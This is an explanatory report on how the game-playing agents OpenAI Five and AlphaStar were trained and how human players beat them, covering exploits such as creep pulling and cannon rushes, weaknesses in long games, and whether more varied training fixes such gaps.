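# Why long games and unfamiliar strategies expose weaknesses in game-playing AI agents

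## The games, the agents and how they were trained

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar are AI agents that learned to play commercial video games at professional level. The American company OpenAI built OpenAI Five for Dota 2, a team game, and Google's DeepMind laboratory built AlphaStar for StarCraft II, a duel. Both agents beat leading professionals but also lost to people, and the people who beat agents of this kind were not always better players than the professionals who lost to them. The clearest example is an earlier OpenAI bot that played Dota 2 one against one. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), the bot beat Sumail, a top player in that format, by six games to none, and Sumail called it unbeatable. Visitors to a tournament event then played more than 1,000 games against the bot, trying anything that might work, and found three kinds of trick that beat it. Some of the winners had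 skill ratings between 6,000 and 7,000, compared with Sumail's 8,300.

OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, in April 2019. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) counted 29 public teams that beat it at least once over the following eight days. It still won 99.4% of more than 7,000 public games, counting those the human side abandoned, so whatever those teams had found was not obvious.

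### Two games in which strength builds up

In Dota 2, two teams of five start from bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls one character, called a hero. Each base contains a large building called the ancient, and a team wins by destroying the other team's ancient. Three paths, guarded by defensive towers, connect the bases. A steady stream of weak computer-controlled soldiers called creeps marches along the paths towards the enemy. Heroes earn gold and experience by killing creeps and enemy heroes. Gold buys items, experience improves abilities, and both make the hero stronger for the rest of the match.

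This growth makes the end of a match very different from its beginning. Berner and colleagues note that a hero who struggles to kill a single creep in the early minutes can often kill many with one stroke by the end. Heroes also grow at different rates. Some are weak at first and become useful only if the match lasts long enough, so a team with several of them has reason to prolong the match, while its opponents have reason to end it early. Playing the first fifteen minutes perfectly is therefore little evidence that a player can handle minute fifty, when the heroes carry more items and have stronger abilities, and most of the outer towers may be gone.

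In StarCraft II, each player chooses one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg) and begins with a small base and a few workers, who gather resources to fund buildings, soldiers and research into new technology. A player who loses every building loses the game. Here too, early choices take time to show results. Buying workers leaves fewer resources for soldiers, and the player recovers the investment only by surviving until the extra income arrives. DeepMind's January announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), compares the game to rock, paper, scissors because no single strategy is best against all others.

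In Dota 2 and StarCraft II, players can't see much of the map, whereas chess and Go players see the whole board. A Dota 2 team sees only what is near its own units and buildings, and a StarCraft II player has to send scouts to learn what the opponent is preparing. Players therefore have to guess, and an opponent can prepare an unusual plan out of sight.

The video games also require far more actions. Dota 2 runs at 30 frames per second, and a match lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five chose an action every fourth frame, or once every 0.133 seconds, for a total of about 20,000 actions per match.

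| Game | Usual length | Actions available at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 80 moves, counting both sides | about 35 |
| Go | about 150 moves | about 250 |
| Dota 2 | about 45 minutes; 20,000 steps for OpenAI Five | 8,000 to 80,000, depending on the hero |
| StarCraft II | about 10 minutes; thousands of actions for AlphaStar | about 10^26 |

The step counts exaggerate the gap somewhat, because most single actions in Dota 2, such as an order to walk somewhere, matter little, whereas almost every move in chess or Go has strategic weight (OpenAI, 2018). The delay between a decision and its result is still a problem. A Dota 2 plan can take many minutes to play out, and by then the agent has taken thousands of further actions, any of which might have caused the result. StarCraft II games usually end sooner, but they can last up to an hour, according to DeepMind.

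### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm then changes the agent's policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The policy is the function that turns what the agent has observed into its next action. In both agents, the policy is a neural network that assigns a probability to each available action, and the agent draws its action from those probabilities. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, a large set of adjustable numbers. OpenAI Five had about 159 million weights, and five identical copies of its network controlled the five heroes.

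Training repeats a short cycle. Machines play with the current weights and record the observations, actions and rewards. The training system also maintains an estimate of how much reward is still to come. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make an action more probable in similar situations if it led to more reward than estimated, and less probable if it led to less. The machines then load the new weights and continue playing. OpenAI's machines sent their records every 256 steps, about 34 seconds of play, instead of waiting for the match to end, because a training match could take up to two hours to run and data that old proved useless or even harmful.

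AlphaStar's main reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. OpenAI Five received a reward for winning and a shaped reward, which is extra reward for intermediate events such as gaining gold or destroying a tower.

An agent that learns this way needs an enormous number of opponents. Self-play supplies them by having the agent play against copies of itself, so the opposition improves as fast as the agent does. OpenAI Five started from random weights, and in its first games the heroes wandered aimlessly around the map. After several hours of training, they were collecting gold from creeps in an orderly way. Within several days, they were raiding the opponents' side for bonuses and moving between the paths to gain a local advantage. OpenAI (2019) reported that the version that beat OG had accumulated about 45,000 years of play over ten months.

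In 80% of those games, the newest version of the agent played against itself. In the other 20%, it played against older versions, because an agent that trains only against its latest self can forget how to beat other opponents. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (October 2019), a second post under that title, illustrates this danger with an agent that switches from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, beating its predecessor each time without improving overall. DeepMind went further than OpenAI in guarding against this by training AlphaStar within a population of agents.

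Most of the map is hidden, so a policy that used only the current observation would lose track of an enemy hero as soon as the hero walked out of sight. Both agents therefore contain a long short-term memory (LSTM), a network component that carries a block of numbers from each step to the next and updates it with every new observation. With it, an agent can respond differently to the same view of the map, depending on what happened earlier in the match. The LSTM held 84% of OpenAI Five's weights.

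The numbers that the LSTM carries serve as the agent's memory and change at every step. Training changes the weights, which determine how the policy responds to those numbers. The weights stayed fixed while the agents played against people, and a policy whose weights are fixed is called a frozen policy. It can still react to an opponent. For example, if self-play has taught it that three missing heroes usually mean an ambush, it can retreat when three heroes go missing. But losing a fight does not change the weights, so the agent will use the same policy if the situation comes up again.

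### Scripts, restrictions and human replays

Hand-written rules, not learning, controlled parts of OpenAI Five's play in Dota 2. They set the order in which heroes bought items and improved their abilities, and chose which items to keep ready for use. They also steered the courier, a unit that carries purchases from the shop to the hero. In matches against people, each hero's main purchases followed a fixed schedule. A human player who sees what the opponents are buying can buy something that counters it, but OpenAI Five could not do this with its main items, however good its policy was. Some rigidity late in a match, when items matter most, could therefore come from the script rather than from reinforcement learning.

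After two defeats at The International, the game's main annual tournament, OpenAI's *The International 2018 Results* listed removing the last scripted logic among the things still to do. The scripts were still in place when the agent beat OG. Berner and colleagues believe the agent could have played better without them, but it was already beating the best players and they saw no reason to do the work.

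OpenAI Five also played a restricted version of the game. It supported 17 of the 117 heroes, and OpenAI removed the items that let a player control several units at once. The company had tried pools of up to 25 heroes. After several weeks the agent played the added heroes at about the level of the top 5% of players and was still improving, but too slowly to reach professional standard before the match with OG. The limits also applied to human players, so the teams that beat OpenAI Five in 2019 had to find winning strategies that didn't use the hundred or so heroes the agent had never encountered.

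In training, the policy received random heroes. For real matches, OpenAI used the agent's estimate of its chance of winning from the first few frames of a game, and computed it for all 4,900,896 possible pairings of two teams. A search program then picked the hero that left the best outcome against the opponents' strongest replies, much as a chess program chooses a move. OpenAI Five used this search only to choose heroes before a match, and relied on the policy alone during play.

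DeepMind's AlphaStar, by contrast, first learned to predict human actions in 971,000 recorded games by players from the top 22%, as Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Imitation alone made it better than 84% of human players. DeepMind then trained it with reinforcement learning, but still penalised it for straying from its imitation of people and sometimes rewarded it for following the opening of a human game.

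AlphaStar began with human games because an agent would almost never discover some good strategies by chance. Suppose a policy has learned to fight well with ground units. If it tries aircraft and handles them clumsily, it loses more often, and training pushes it back to ground units. It would have to stumble on a long and precise sequence of actions, thousands of steps in all, to find out that aircraft are worth building. Human games gave AlphaStar a working version of many such strategies from the start. OpenAI Five had no comparable source, since the only human data in its training was a record of which items people usually buy, which OpenAI used to vary the purchases in practice games. A strategy that every keen amateur knows could therefore be entirely new to OpenAI Five if no copy of it had happened to play that way.

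### Long games, unfamiliar strategies and failures to adapt

Accounts of how people beat these agents tend to conflate long games, unfamiliar strategies and failures to adapt, which can occur separately. A long game lasts about as long as an even match between people, or longer; in Dota 2 that is around 45 minutes. An unfamiliar strategy is one that rarely or never came up in the agent's training, whether or not people know it well. An agent fails to adapt when its current opponent's play calls for a change in behaviour and it doesn't make a useful one, either within a match or over a series of matches.

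In a hypothetical Dota 2 match, an agent plays five good amateurs. Both sides play in ordinary ways that the agent has seen thousands of times. Neither gains a decisive lead, and after fifty-five minutes the agent loses the last big fight because two of its heroes stand slightly too far forward. The match is long, but the amateurs have no habit that the agent should have noticed and countered.

In another hypothetical match, the same amateurs spend the opening minutes luring the agent's creeps away from their path, a trick that no copy of the agent ever tried in self-play. The agent loses a tower, then sends two heroes back and stops the luring, but it has already lost too much ground and loses the match in twenty-two minutes. An unfamiliar strategy can therefore beat the agent in a short game, even when the agent adapts to it.

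A team of five amateurs could also beat the agent by ambushing the same hero at the same river crossing every three minutes. The agent encountered more ambushes in training than any human could, and crossing there is a sound choice against opponents who spread their ambushes around the map. But the agent does not adjust to this particular team, so it crosses for the sixth time just as it did the first and loses within half an hour.

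Real defeats are harder to trace to a single cause. One trick that beat the 2017 bot repeated the luring described above: a player drew dozens of creeps into a chase around the map until the bot's tower fell by attrition. OpenAI attributed the success of such tricks to situations very different from those the bot had seen, which makes the strategy unfamiliar. But the trick also had to work repeatedly within one game, so a bot that changed its response after the first few waves might have survived.

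AlphaStar's official ratings are even less informative about adaptation. It played on the public server under anonymous accounts, against opponents the matchmaking system selected. This was a fair way to measure its strength against the general player population, but it gave those players little chance to study the agent and come back with a plan. Vinyals and colleagues say that the tests did not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar was under repeated play.

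## How OpenAI Five and AlphaStar were beaten

The people who queued to play the one-on-one Dota 2 bot in 2017 knew they were playing a bot and only wanted to beat it. OpenAI Five then played a number of professional teams and lost to several of them. In 2019, OpenAI repeated the 2017 experiment with OpenAI Five on a much larger scale.

### The one-on-one bot of 2017

In early July 2017, the bot barely got its first win against a semi-professional tester rated 7,500. Between 7 and 11 August, it won 27 of 30 games against six current or former professionals, according to OpenAI's published results. It beat Arteezy, the highest rated of the six at 10,000, ten times in a row.

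One of the bot's three defeats was to Pajkatt, who bought a magic wand, an item that restores health, unusually early. He baited the bot into a fight and healed himself partway through. The bot was generally very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never faced an opponent with an early wand. OpenAI added the purchase to the bot's training.

The bot changed from day to day, so each result applies to only one version of it. Sumail lost six straight games to the 10 August version, but he won two out of three against the 9 August version, which beat Arteezy, another top professional, ten times in a row.

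Visitors to the event then played more than 1,000 games against the bot. Rethink Research estimated that around 50 people beat it, so it probably still won most games. A one-on-one match ends when one player has killed the other twice or destroyed a tower, and the three kinds of exploit were different ways to reach one of those endings.

Creep pulling went after the tower. Each side has a row of towers along the path, with the third and last of them close to its base, and new creeps set out from there in regular waves. In a normal game the two sides' creeps meet in the middle and kill each other, so neither tower suffers much. The exploit broke this balance as follows:

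1. The player walked past the fighting to the stretch between the bot's second and third towers, just as a new wave of the bot's creeps appeared.
2. The player provoked the creeps, which gave chase, and led them off the path.
3. The player's own creeps now met no opposition, so they walked up to the bot's tower and began to hit it.
4. When the next wave appeared, the player collected that one too, and ended up running around the map with dozens of creeps behind.
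5. The tower lost health with every wave until it fell.

No step in this requires fast reactions or good aim.

The other two exploits relied on early kills. In one, the player bought an orb of venom and a wind lace, two cheap items that together made the player much faster than the bot at the start of the match. The player used this speed to get a quick first kill, then had to build on that lead to get a second. In the other, the player killed the bot at the lowest level by landing three to five "razes", spells that strike a patch of ground a fixed distance away, within a short time. This was mostly a matter of aiming better than the bot dodged. OpenAI noted that it took a lot of skill, and that several players rated between 6,000 and 7,000 managed it.

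Match length had little to do with the 2017 defeats. The two exploits that killed the bot depended on an advantage in the opening minutes, and only creep pulling needed time to work. Not every unusual plan succeeded. One visitor tried to distract the bot by rushing it with couriers, but the bot still won.

### The defeats of August 2018

A year later OpenAI had a team of five, which played its first big public match, called the Benchmark, in early August 2018. Its opponents were five players ranked in the top 0.05%, most of them former professionals who had become commentators. PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* describes two quick wins for the agent. The human team conceded the first game after 21 minutes and lost the second after 24.

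OpenAI Five still showed two weaknesses. In the second game, a human player cut off one of the agent's heroes with Fissure, a spell of the hero Earthshaker that raises a wall of rock. The trapped hero stood still until the human players killed it, rather than looking for a way around. OpenAI Five also dealt badly with invisibility. Several times the human players turned invisible and left a fight with little resistance, and the agent often placed its wards, stationary items that reveal part of the map, where they were useless. OpenAI's staff already knew about the weakness against invisibility. Neither problem came close to making the agent lose a game.

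OpenAI Five did lose the third game, for a different reason. OpenAI let the online audience choose the agent's heroes, and the audience chose a very weak combination. Before play began, the agent estimated its chance of winning at 2.9%. This was a handicap match, but it gives some idea of how much a result can depend on the line-up.

Within days, OpenAI Five was also losing even contests. The Register's *OpenAI bots smashed in their first clash against human Dota 2 pros* (2018) quotes a message from OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman about a best-of-three series on 9 August against Team Secret, then ranked fourth among professional teams. OpenAI Five won the first game while Secret adjusted to its way of playing, then lost the next two. Several non-professional teams also beat it the following week. Secret improved between games and the agent apparently did not, which may explain the order of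 the results, but three games are too few to rule out chance.

At The International later that month, OpenAI Five played under harder conditions than at the Benchmark. A third party supplied the line-ups, so the agent could not pick its own heroes. At the Benchmark, each hero also had a private, invulnerable courier, and a constant supply of healing items let the agent's heroes keep attacking when a human team would have returned to base to recover. At The International, each team had one courier, which the enemy could kill. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), the agent had trained under this rule for only six days.

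OpenAI Five first played paiN Gaming, a Brazilian team among the best 18 in the world, on 22 August. The match lasted about 51 minutes. Three of the agent's heroes briefly walked in circles at the start, but about a third of the way in, the agent was winning fights and collecting more gold. The human players responded by destroying its towers one after another. OpenAI Five stayed ahead on kills, but it lost all its heroes at once in the last battle, and paiN quickly destroyed the undefended ancient.

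The next day the agent played a group of Chinese stars, three of whom had once been on the same team. The Register's *Game over, machines* (2018) reports that the agent's heroes attacked the towers within two minutes and led by nine kills to four. But the human players had been collecting gold. They caught up on kills, and the agent lost two towers while its heroes were elsewhere. At 23 minutes the sides were about level. From then on the Chinese team won the big fights, spent its growing lead in gold on stronger items, and destroyed every tower before winning at 45 minutes.

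OpenAI judged that the agent had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games. Both lasted 45 minutes or more, which counts as long in this report, so they are the natural starting point for the idea that such agents play worse late in a game.

Observers named several faults, most of them in where the heroes were rather than how they fought. The best known concerns Roshan, a powerful monster that lives in a pit on the map. Killing Roshan earns a team gold and an item that revives a dead hero, but it takes several heroes and leaves the rest of the map exposed. Against paiN, the agent's heroes lingered outside the pit without committing to the fight. Against the Chinese team, the two towers fell while the agent's heroes were fighting Roshan. WIN.gg also faulted the agent for spending too much time in the pit and for placing wards in questionable spots.

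The Wire added that OpenAI Five's five heroes seemed to avoid splitting up, even when nothing required them to stay together, and the human players exploited this. The map takes a long time to cross, so a team normally has to spread out to hold an advantage, watch for ambushes and harass its opponents in several places. The agent's coordination in group fights was flawless, but it wasted strong spells, which take a long time to recharge, by casting them with few or no enemies nearby or on opponents too weak to justify them.

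Mike Cook, who researches AI and games at Falmouth, wrote after the paiN match, in remarks TechRadar reprinted, that the agent was still very good from moment to moment but seemed bad at large-scale decisions. This fits the scores of both matches, in which the agent did well on kills but badly on buildings, and only buildings decide a game of Dota 2. Still, these are the impressions of people who watched two games and already knew the results. Nobody replayed the positions with the heroes spread out, or without the visits to Roshan.

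Opinions differ on the effect of the courier change. The Wire thought the agent's heroes behaved as though their items would reach them wherever they were, which was no longer true under the new rule. OpenAI did not believe the change caused the losses, and blamed too little training, some bugs and the remaining scripts. Between the two matches, OpenAI's engineers also reduced the shaped reward for things like kills and gold, hoping the agent would concentrate more on winning, Filip Wolski of OpenAI told The Register. This adjustment had at most a day to take effect, and the agent lost again.

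Berner and colleagues describe more generally how the agent's style changed over its ten months of training. Early on, it put large group fights ahead of gathering resources. When the fights went well, it won in under 20 minutes. When opponents avoided them, it fell too far behind to recover and lost games that often lasted more than 45 minutes. The training run began on 30 June 2018, so the agent that played at The International had been training for less than two months. Later versions avoided fights when they were behind and collected gold until they caught up.

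### The world champions and the public

By April 2019, OpenAI Five had received roughly eight times as much training as it had by The International. In OpenAI's tests, the new version beat the old one 99.9% of the time, but they played on an updated edition of the game that only the new version had trained on. The new version had also won a series of private matches against professional teams before it played OG in public on 13 April.

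WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* describes how OG built its first line-up around OpenAI Five's supposed weaknesses, a vulnerability to early ambushes and an inability to deal with randomness. Topson, one of OG's stars, played Riki, a hero who can turn invisible, while a teammate intercepted creeps behind the enemy's lines. The plan worked at first, and the sides were level. Then the agent began to look for group fights and kept winning them, often with heroes who survived with very little health.

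In the second game the agent dominated from the start. It was destroying buildings inside OG's base at 17 minutes, and OG conceded soon afterwards. So the agent's trouble with invisibility, which good players had spotted in August, did not help the best team in the world in April. Either training had fixed the weakness, or it had never been large enough to decide a match, or OG exploited it poorly. WIN.gg allows for the last explanation, since OG had not tested its tactics beforehand.

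Engadget's *AI defeated a top-tier 'Dota 2' esports team* argued that OpenAI Five still preferred short-term strategies to long-term planning. It said the agent won mainly because its early gambles succeeded, and that OG might have done better if the agent had not taken the lead. This may be right, but the match could not test it because OG never had a large lead to defend late in the game.

OpenAI then let anyone play against OpenAI Five from 18 to 21 April, in an event called Arena. It knew that its one-on-one bot was vulnerable to clever strategies and wanted to find out whether OpenAI Five was too. In total, 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games against it, and 29 of those teams won 42 games.

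OpenAI Five's well-known 99.4% win rate includes games that human teams abandoned. Teams often left when they were losing, and some left as soon as they saw the line-ups. Because the agent never left, OpenAI counted all 3,140 abandoned games as wins for it, and they made up more than two in five of its wins.

| Treatment of abandoned games | Agent's wins | Games | Win rate | Human wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
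| Counted as wins for the agent | 7,215 | 7,257 | 99.4% | 1 in 173 |
| Left out | 4,075 | 4,117 | 99.0% | 1 in 98 |

Leaving these games out understates the agents' win rate, because most of the teams that gave up were presumably losing. Counting all of them as wins overstates it, since Berner and colleagues accept that a few ended for technical or personal reasons, and a team that leaves after seeing the line-ups hasn't lost yet. The true rate lies between the two rows. Leaving the games out lowers the agents' win rate only slightly, but it nearly doubles the frequency of human wins.

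GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that the first human victory came after 459 games, a little over six hours into the event. The 115 people who were on a winning side were excellent players, though mostly not famous. Their average rating was 6,500, and 63% of them held the game's highest rank. Even the teams that beat the agent at least once won only 24% of their games against it.

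One team won ten times, almost a quarter of all human victories. The other 28 teams shared the remaining 32 wins, so at least 24 of them won only once. Luck could explain a single win in dozens of attempts by strong players, but ten wins look more like the result of a method. However, GamesBeat does not describe how that team won or how often it lost, and a very good team that played all weekend might reach ten wins without any exploit.

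Brockman concluded that the players had worked together to catalogue the agent's weaknesses and still had not found an exploit that was easy to carry out. The comparison with 2017 partly supports him. In 2017 a visitor could win by leading creeps around the map, and the tricks were simple enough to sort into three kinds. Arena players found nothing so simple, although they spent an average of two and a half hours each against OpenAI Five, and one spent nearly 30. But they had only four days to study the agent, and OpenAI retired it from competition afterwards.

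### AlphaStar's ten wins, and MaNa's reply

DeepMind played its first matches against professionals in secret. On 12 December 2018 AlphaStar beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0, and a week later it beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz by the same score. DeepMind estimated that MaNa was among the ten strongest Protoss players in the world. TLO specialises in Zerg, but both series were Protoss against Protoss, so he was playing his second race. All ten games took place on one map.

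AlphaStar's ten wins are less informative about exploits than they look, because the two professionals met a new agent from DeepMind's training population in every game. Anything MaNa noticed about his opponent's habits in game two might not apply in game three. Each agent also saw everything visible to its side at once, whereas a human player has to move a camera around the map to look closely at one part at a time.

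AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than either professional, and DeepMind concluded that it had won by making better decisions. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) looked at short bursts instead of averages. In every game it won against MaNa, AlphaStar reached nearly 500 actions a minute or more for five seconds during combat. In 15 matches between human professionals, combat bursts mostly fell between 200 and 350, and Korzekwa found none that clearly passed 450 without repeated or pointless key presses. He thought this advantage had substantially influenced the result, but acknowledged that the question was harder to settle than DeepMind's critics supposed.

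On 24 January 2019 DeepMind announced the results in a live broadcast, and MaNa played one more game. His opponent was a new version of AlphaStar that had to use a camera much as people do, and that had trained for only seven days. The Escapist gives the sequence of moves that decided it:

1. AlphaStar assembled a much larger army than MaNa's and set off across the map to finish the game.
2. MaNa flew a couple of units into the middle of AlphaStar's base. They travelled in a warp prism, an aircraft that carries Protoss ground troops. They could do some damage there but were no serious threat.
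3. AlphaStar turned its whole army round and marched it home.
4. As the army arrived, MaNa picked up his units and flew them out of reach.
5. AlphaStar's army set off again. MaNa brought the units back, and the army turned round again.
6. This went on until MaNa had built an army that could beat AlphaStar's. He then won the game.

This tactic, called harassment, is an ordinary part of professional StarCraft. Players don't expect it to win a game outright, because the defender has many good answers. AlphaStar could have left a few soldiers at home, put up defensive buildings, or made one or two aircraft to shoot down the transport. It could also have ignored the raid and continued an attack that would probably have won. Instead, it responded the same way each time.

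Korzekwa considers three explanations for the loss. Managing the camera may have been too hard for the agent, seven days of training may have been too little, or AlphaStar may always have had flaws like these and MaNa needed a few games to find them. He favours the first two. This version seemed worse than its predecessors at handling events on opposite sides of the map and less willing to divide its army, as would be expected if it had to remember what it could no longer see. It had also trained for about as long as the agents that beat TLO, and those agents lost 94% of their games against the ones that later beat MaNa in December.

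The Escapist doubted that the camera was the cause, and DeepMind's internal ranking supports that doubt, since the camera version ranked almost as high as the version that saw everything. But the ranking came from games between AlphaStar agents. If none of them had learned to harass an opponent with a transport, a weakness against that tactic would not have lowered any agent's score. Nobody tried the same raid on the December agents, so this one game can't separate the three reasons.

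### AlphaStar on the public server

From July 2019 AlphaStar played on the European server against people who had agreed that they might face it but were not told when they did. It now used the camera in every game and played under speed limits that DeepMind had worked out with professional players. Some opponents still identified it. Replays showed that it never used control groups, the shortcuts serious players use to select sets of units. Vinyals and colleagues stopped one round of tests early because players had identified AlphaStar after 50 games, and they spread the final round over several accounts.

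Korzekwa collected players' observations of suspected AlphaStar accounts. The accounts sometimes blocked their own way out of the base with buildings. They also crowded soldiers into a dangerous bottleneck to reach one well-placed enemy, and stuck to a plan that was not working. Even so, they won 90 to 95% of their games at first. The identifications were well-informed guesses, and people are more likely to publish a recording in which the opponent did something absurd.

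The final version of AlphaStar played 30 games with each race. Its ratings were 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg, which put it in Grandmaster, the top league, and above 99.8% of ranked players. To check their rating calculation, Vinyals and colleagues applied it to TLO's 200 latest matches and got 6,334. AlphaStar's rating with its best race was therefore slightly below TLO's. An earlier version had beaten TLO 5–0, but that version could see more and act faster, and TLO was playing his second race.

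DeepMind published recordings of all these games, and other researchers studied them. Huang, Wu and colleagues, who developed a successor to AlphaStar, report in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* that Grandmaster players easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush. In a cannon rush, a Protoss player sends a worker across the map in the opening minutes to build photon cannons, which are defensive gun towers, in or beside the enemy's base. A defender can usually stop the attack if they see the first building go up, but if they notice late, they have to fight finished cannons with hardly any army.

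Huang and colleagues connect these losses with a lack of scouting. AlphaStar rarely sent units to find out what its opponent was doing, so it was slow to respond to unexpected plans. Their table lists only 14 Protoss mirror matches against non-professional players, of which AlphaStar won 11 and lost 3. Three losses are enough to show that the weakness was real, but too few to estimate how often a determined opponent could have exploited it.

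Every experienced player also knows the cannon rush. DeepMind's January account mentions very quick cannon rushes among the risky strategies that AlphaStar's agents favoured early in training and later discarded. The final version came from a different population of agents, but these losses can't be explained by simply assuming that the strategy was new to every agent AlphaStar had trained against.

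A cannon rush succeeds or fails in the first few minutes, so it doesn't show whether AlphaStar had particular trouble in long games. Vinyals and colleagues break down its results by race and opponent rating, not by match length, and Huang and colleagues sort its defeats by strategy. A typical game took about ten minutes, so 90 games would include few very long ones. The claim that these agents play worse in long games therefore rests mainly on evidence from Dota 2, specifically the two defeats at The International and the early agent's drawn-out losses that Berner and colleagues describe.

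## The view that the losses show gaps in training

After the two defeats at The International, OpenAI concluded that its agent needed more training, bug fixes and less scripted logic. It kept training the same agent and didn't look for a different kind of algorithm. The machine learning researcher Alex Irpan (2019) took a similar view the day after OpenAI Five beat OG. He argued that once an agent plays at semi-professional level, reaching professional level mostly takes training time and small, steady improvements. He had given OG a chance only if the match rules differed radically from the previous year's.

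On this view, an agent fails in situations that its training games rarely covered, and training on more games with more variety will fix this. OpenAI's Greg Brockman expressed an optimistic form of this view to Quartz: "As long as the AI can explore, it will learn, given enough time."

### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it meets in use. It matters because training raises the agent's average reward, and a situation affects that average only in proportion to how often it occurs in training.

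Suppose an agent always loses after a certain kind of ambush, but the ambush comes up in only one training game in a million. Fixing this weakness would raise the agent's win rate in training by at most 0.0001 percentage points, so training does almost nothing to correct it. A person who discovers the weakness can set up the ambush in every game, and the agent will lose every time, even though its weights haven't changed.

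The same reasoning can explain trouble in long games. Many matches end before the fiftieth minute, so training includes fewer late positions than early ones. Late positions also vary more, because the heroes carry different items and different towers have fallen, which leaves even fewer examples of each kind. If agents struggle with both late positions and strange openings because they have seen too few examples, better training should help with both.

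### What OpenAI varied

OpenAI's first Dota 2 agent, in March 2017, beat other bots but struggled against people. OpenAI then randomised the health, speed and starting level of the units during training, and the agent began to beat people. Later, a test player consistently beat the one-on-one bot until OpenAI increased the randomisation, and then he started to lose. These episodes suggest that randomisation helped, but they were not controlled tests, because the bot was also getting more training in the meantime.

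OpenAI Five kept this approach. Berner and colleagues list five things that varied from one training game to the next:

| What varied | How it varied | What OpenAI wanted to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Heroes began with slightly different levels, gold, armour, speed and other attributes | Repetitive games, in which an agent settles early on one way of playing |
| Roshan's health | Anywhere between zero and the full amount | An agent that loses to Roshan early in training and never goes near it again |
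| Line-ups | Both teams drew their heroes at random | Weak play with or against unusual teams |
| Item builds | The program swapped, added or removed some of the usual purchases | Weak play against opponents who buy something unexpected |
| Lane assignment | Each hero had to keep to some of the three paths, and lost reward for leaving them | Five heroes who stay in one group and give up the gold elsewhere |

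Randomisation can also help an agent discover a strategy, as the example of Roshan's health shows. Killing Roshan at full health takes a long series of correct actions, which an untrained team will almost never complete by luck. When Roshan starts with very little health, a few blows are enough, so the agent can learn that killing Roshan brings a reward and then practise on stronger versions. The randomisation may also have taught the agent to check Roshan's pit in case he was nearly dead, which is one guess at why its heroes hung around outside the pit against paiN Gaming.

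Lane assignment had a less convincing result. OpenAI introduced it to add variety to training and break its agents' habit of moving as a group of five and fighting whoever came their way. It was in use by June 2018, but in August observers still complained that the heroes stuck together. This may be because the penalty for leaving a lane ended at a random time in each training game rather than lasting the whole match. Berner and colleagues later ran an ablation, comparing training with and without lane assignment, and found that it brought little benefit.

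### The early magic wand

The best argument for filling gaps in training comes from the one-on-one bot's loss in August 2017 to Pajkatt, who bought a magic wand early. The bot had trained with a few dozen item builds that OpenAI had approved, and Pajkatt's was not among them. OpenAI added his build, and copies of the bot could then use it against each other.

By Thursday the bot was beating Sumail, who noticed that it had learned to cast its razes from where the enemy couldn't see it. A wand stores a charge only when an enemy casts a spell within sight, so casting from out of sight made the opponent's wand weaker. OpenAI had supplied the missing wand, but nobody had taught the bot this tactic, and OpenAI's staff hadn't known about the rule. The timing doesn't prove that the new item build produced the habit, but it is the sort of result the view predicts.

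Self-play also closed a gap on its own that week. On Wednesday, the newest version of the bot kept losing a lot of health in the first clash of creeps because it was baiting its opponents, which were other copies of the bot, into attacking too eagerly. With further self-play, the bot learned to counter the bait.

OpenAI expected that it could fix the other exploits of 2017 in much the same way as the wand, but some would have taken more work. The wand was missing from the item list, and adding it required no knowledge of how to play against it. Creep pulling is a long series of actions, and no change to the starting gold or the item list makes an opponent do it. Somebody would have to program an opponent that pulls creeps, reward the behaviour, or wait for a copy of the bot to discover it.

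### What further training achieved

OpenAI attributed the change in results between The International and the match with OG to the eightfold increase in training. The later version won 99.9% of its games against the earlier one, which fits this explanation even allowing for the later version's advantage on the updated edition of the game.

But OpenAI also changed the agent itself. Three days after the agent's second defeat, it doubled the size of the LSTM, taking the whole network from about 44 million weights to 157 million. Over the following months, it gave the policy new observations and actions. The 99.9% therefore measures the combined effect of more experience, a larger network and several months of engineering.

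OpenAI's next experiment separates these causes a little better. In 2019, Berner and colleagues trained a new agent, called Rerun, from random weights, using the final network architecture and the final version of the game throughout. After two months and about a fifth of the original's computing power, Rerun was winning more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. It was still improving when OpenAI stopped the run.

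Rerun is evidence against the simplest form of the view, that total training time decides everything. It fits better with the idea that the content of the training games matters. Much of the original agent's experience came from earlier versions of Dota 2, under different rules and with a smaller network, while all of Rerun's came from the game it would be tested on. Rerun also had better training settings, so the content of its games may explain only part of its advantage.

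Both percentages show a large gain in general strength. But they come from games between agents with similar training, so they can't show whether either new agent would have coped better with a person who led its creeps around the map.

### Variety on its own

Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026) tested variety more directly in *Stack more levels*. They trained agents to play Super Mario Bros. with the same algorithm OpenAI Five used, changing only the number of different levels in the training set and keeping total training time the same. They tested the agents on 1,000 new levels, giving them ten attempts at each and counting a level as won if any attempt succeeded.

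| Agent | 100 training levels | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded only for progress and finishing | 9.1% | 46.2% | 63.0% | 64.8% |
| Also rewarded for collecting things | 20.2% | 53.5% | 75.1% | 85.5% |
| Also rewarded for killing enemies | 22.2% | 54.0% | 82.3% | 68.0% |

The gain from 100 levels to 10,000 is strong evidence that variety itself helps, since none of these agents had extra training time. The results in the last column are more mixed. Arimura and colleagues suggest that the enemy-killing agent got worse because it visited each of the 50,000 levels less often, and its riskier style may have needed more practice. When training time is fixed, more variety leaves less time for repetition. Mario's levels also have no opponent who looks for the agent's weaknesses.

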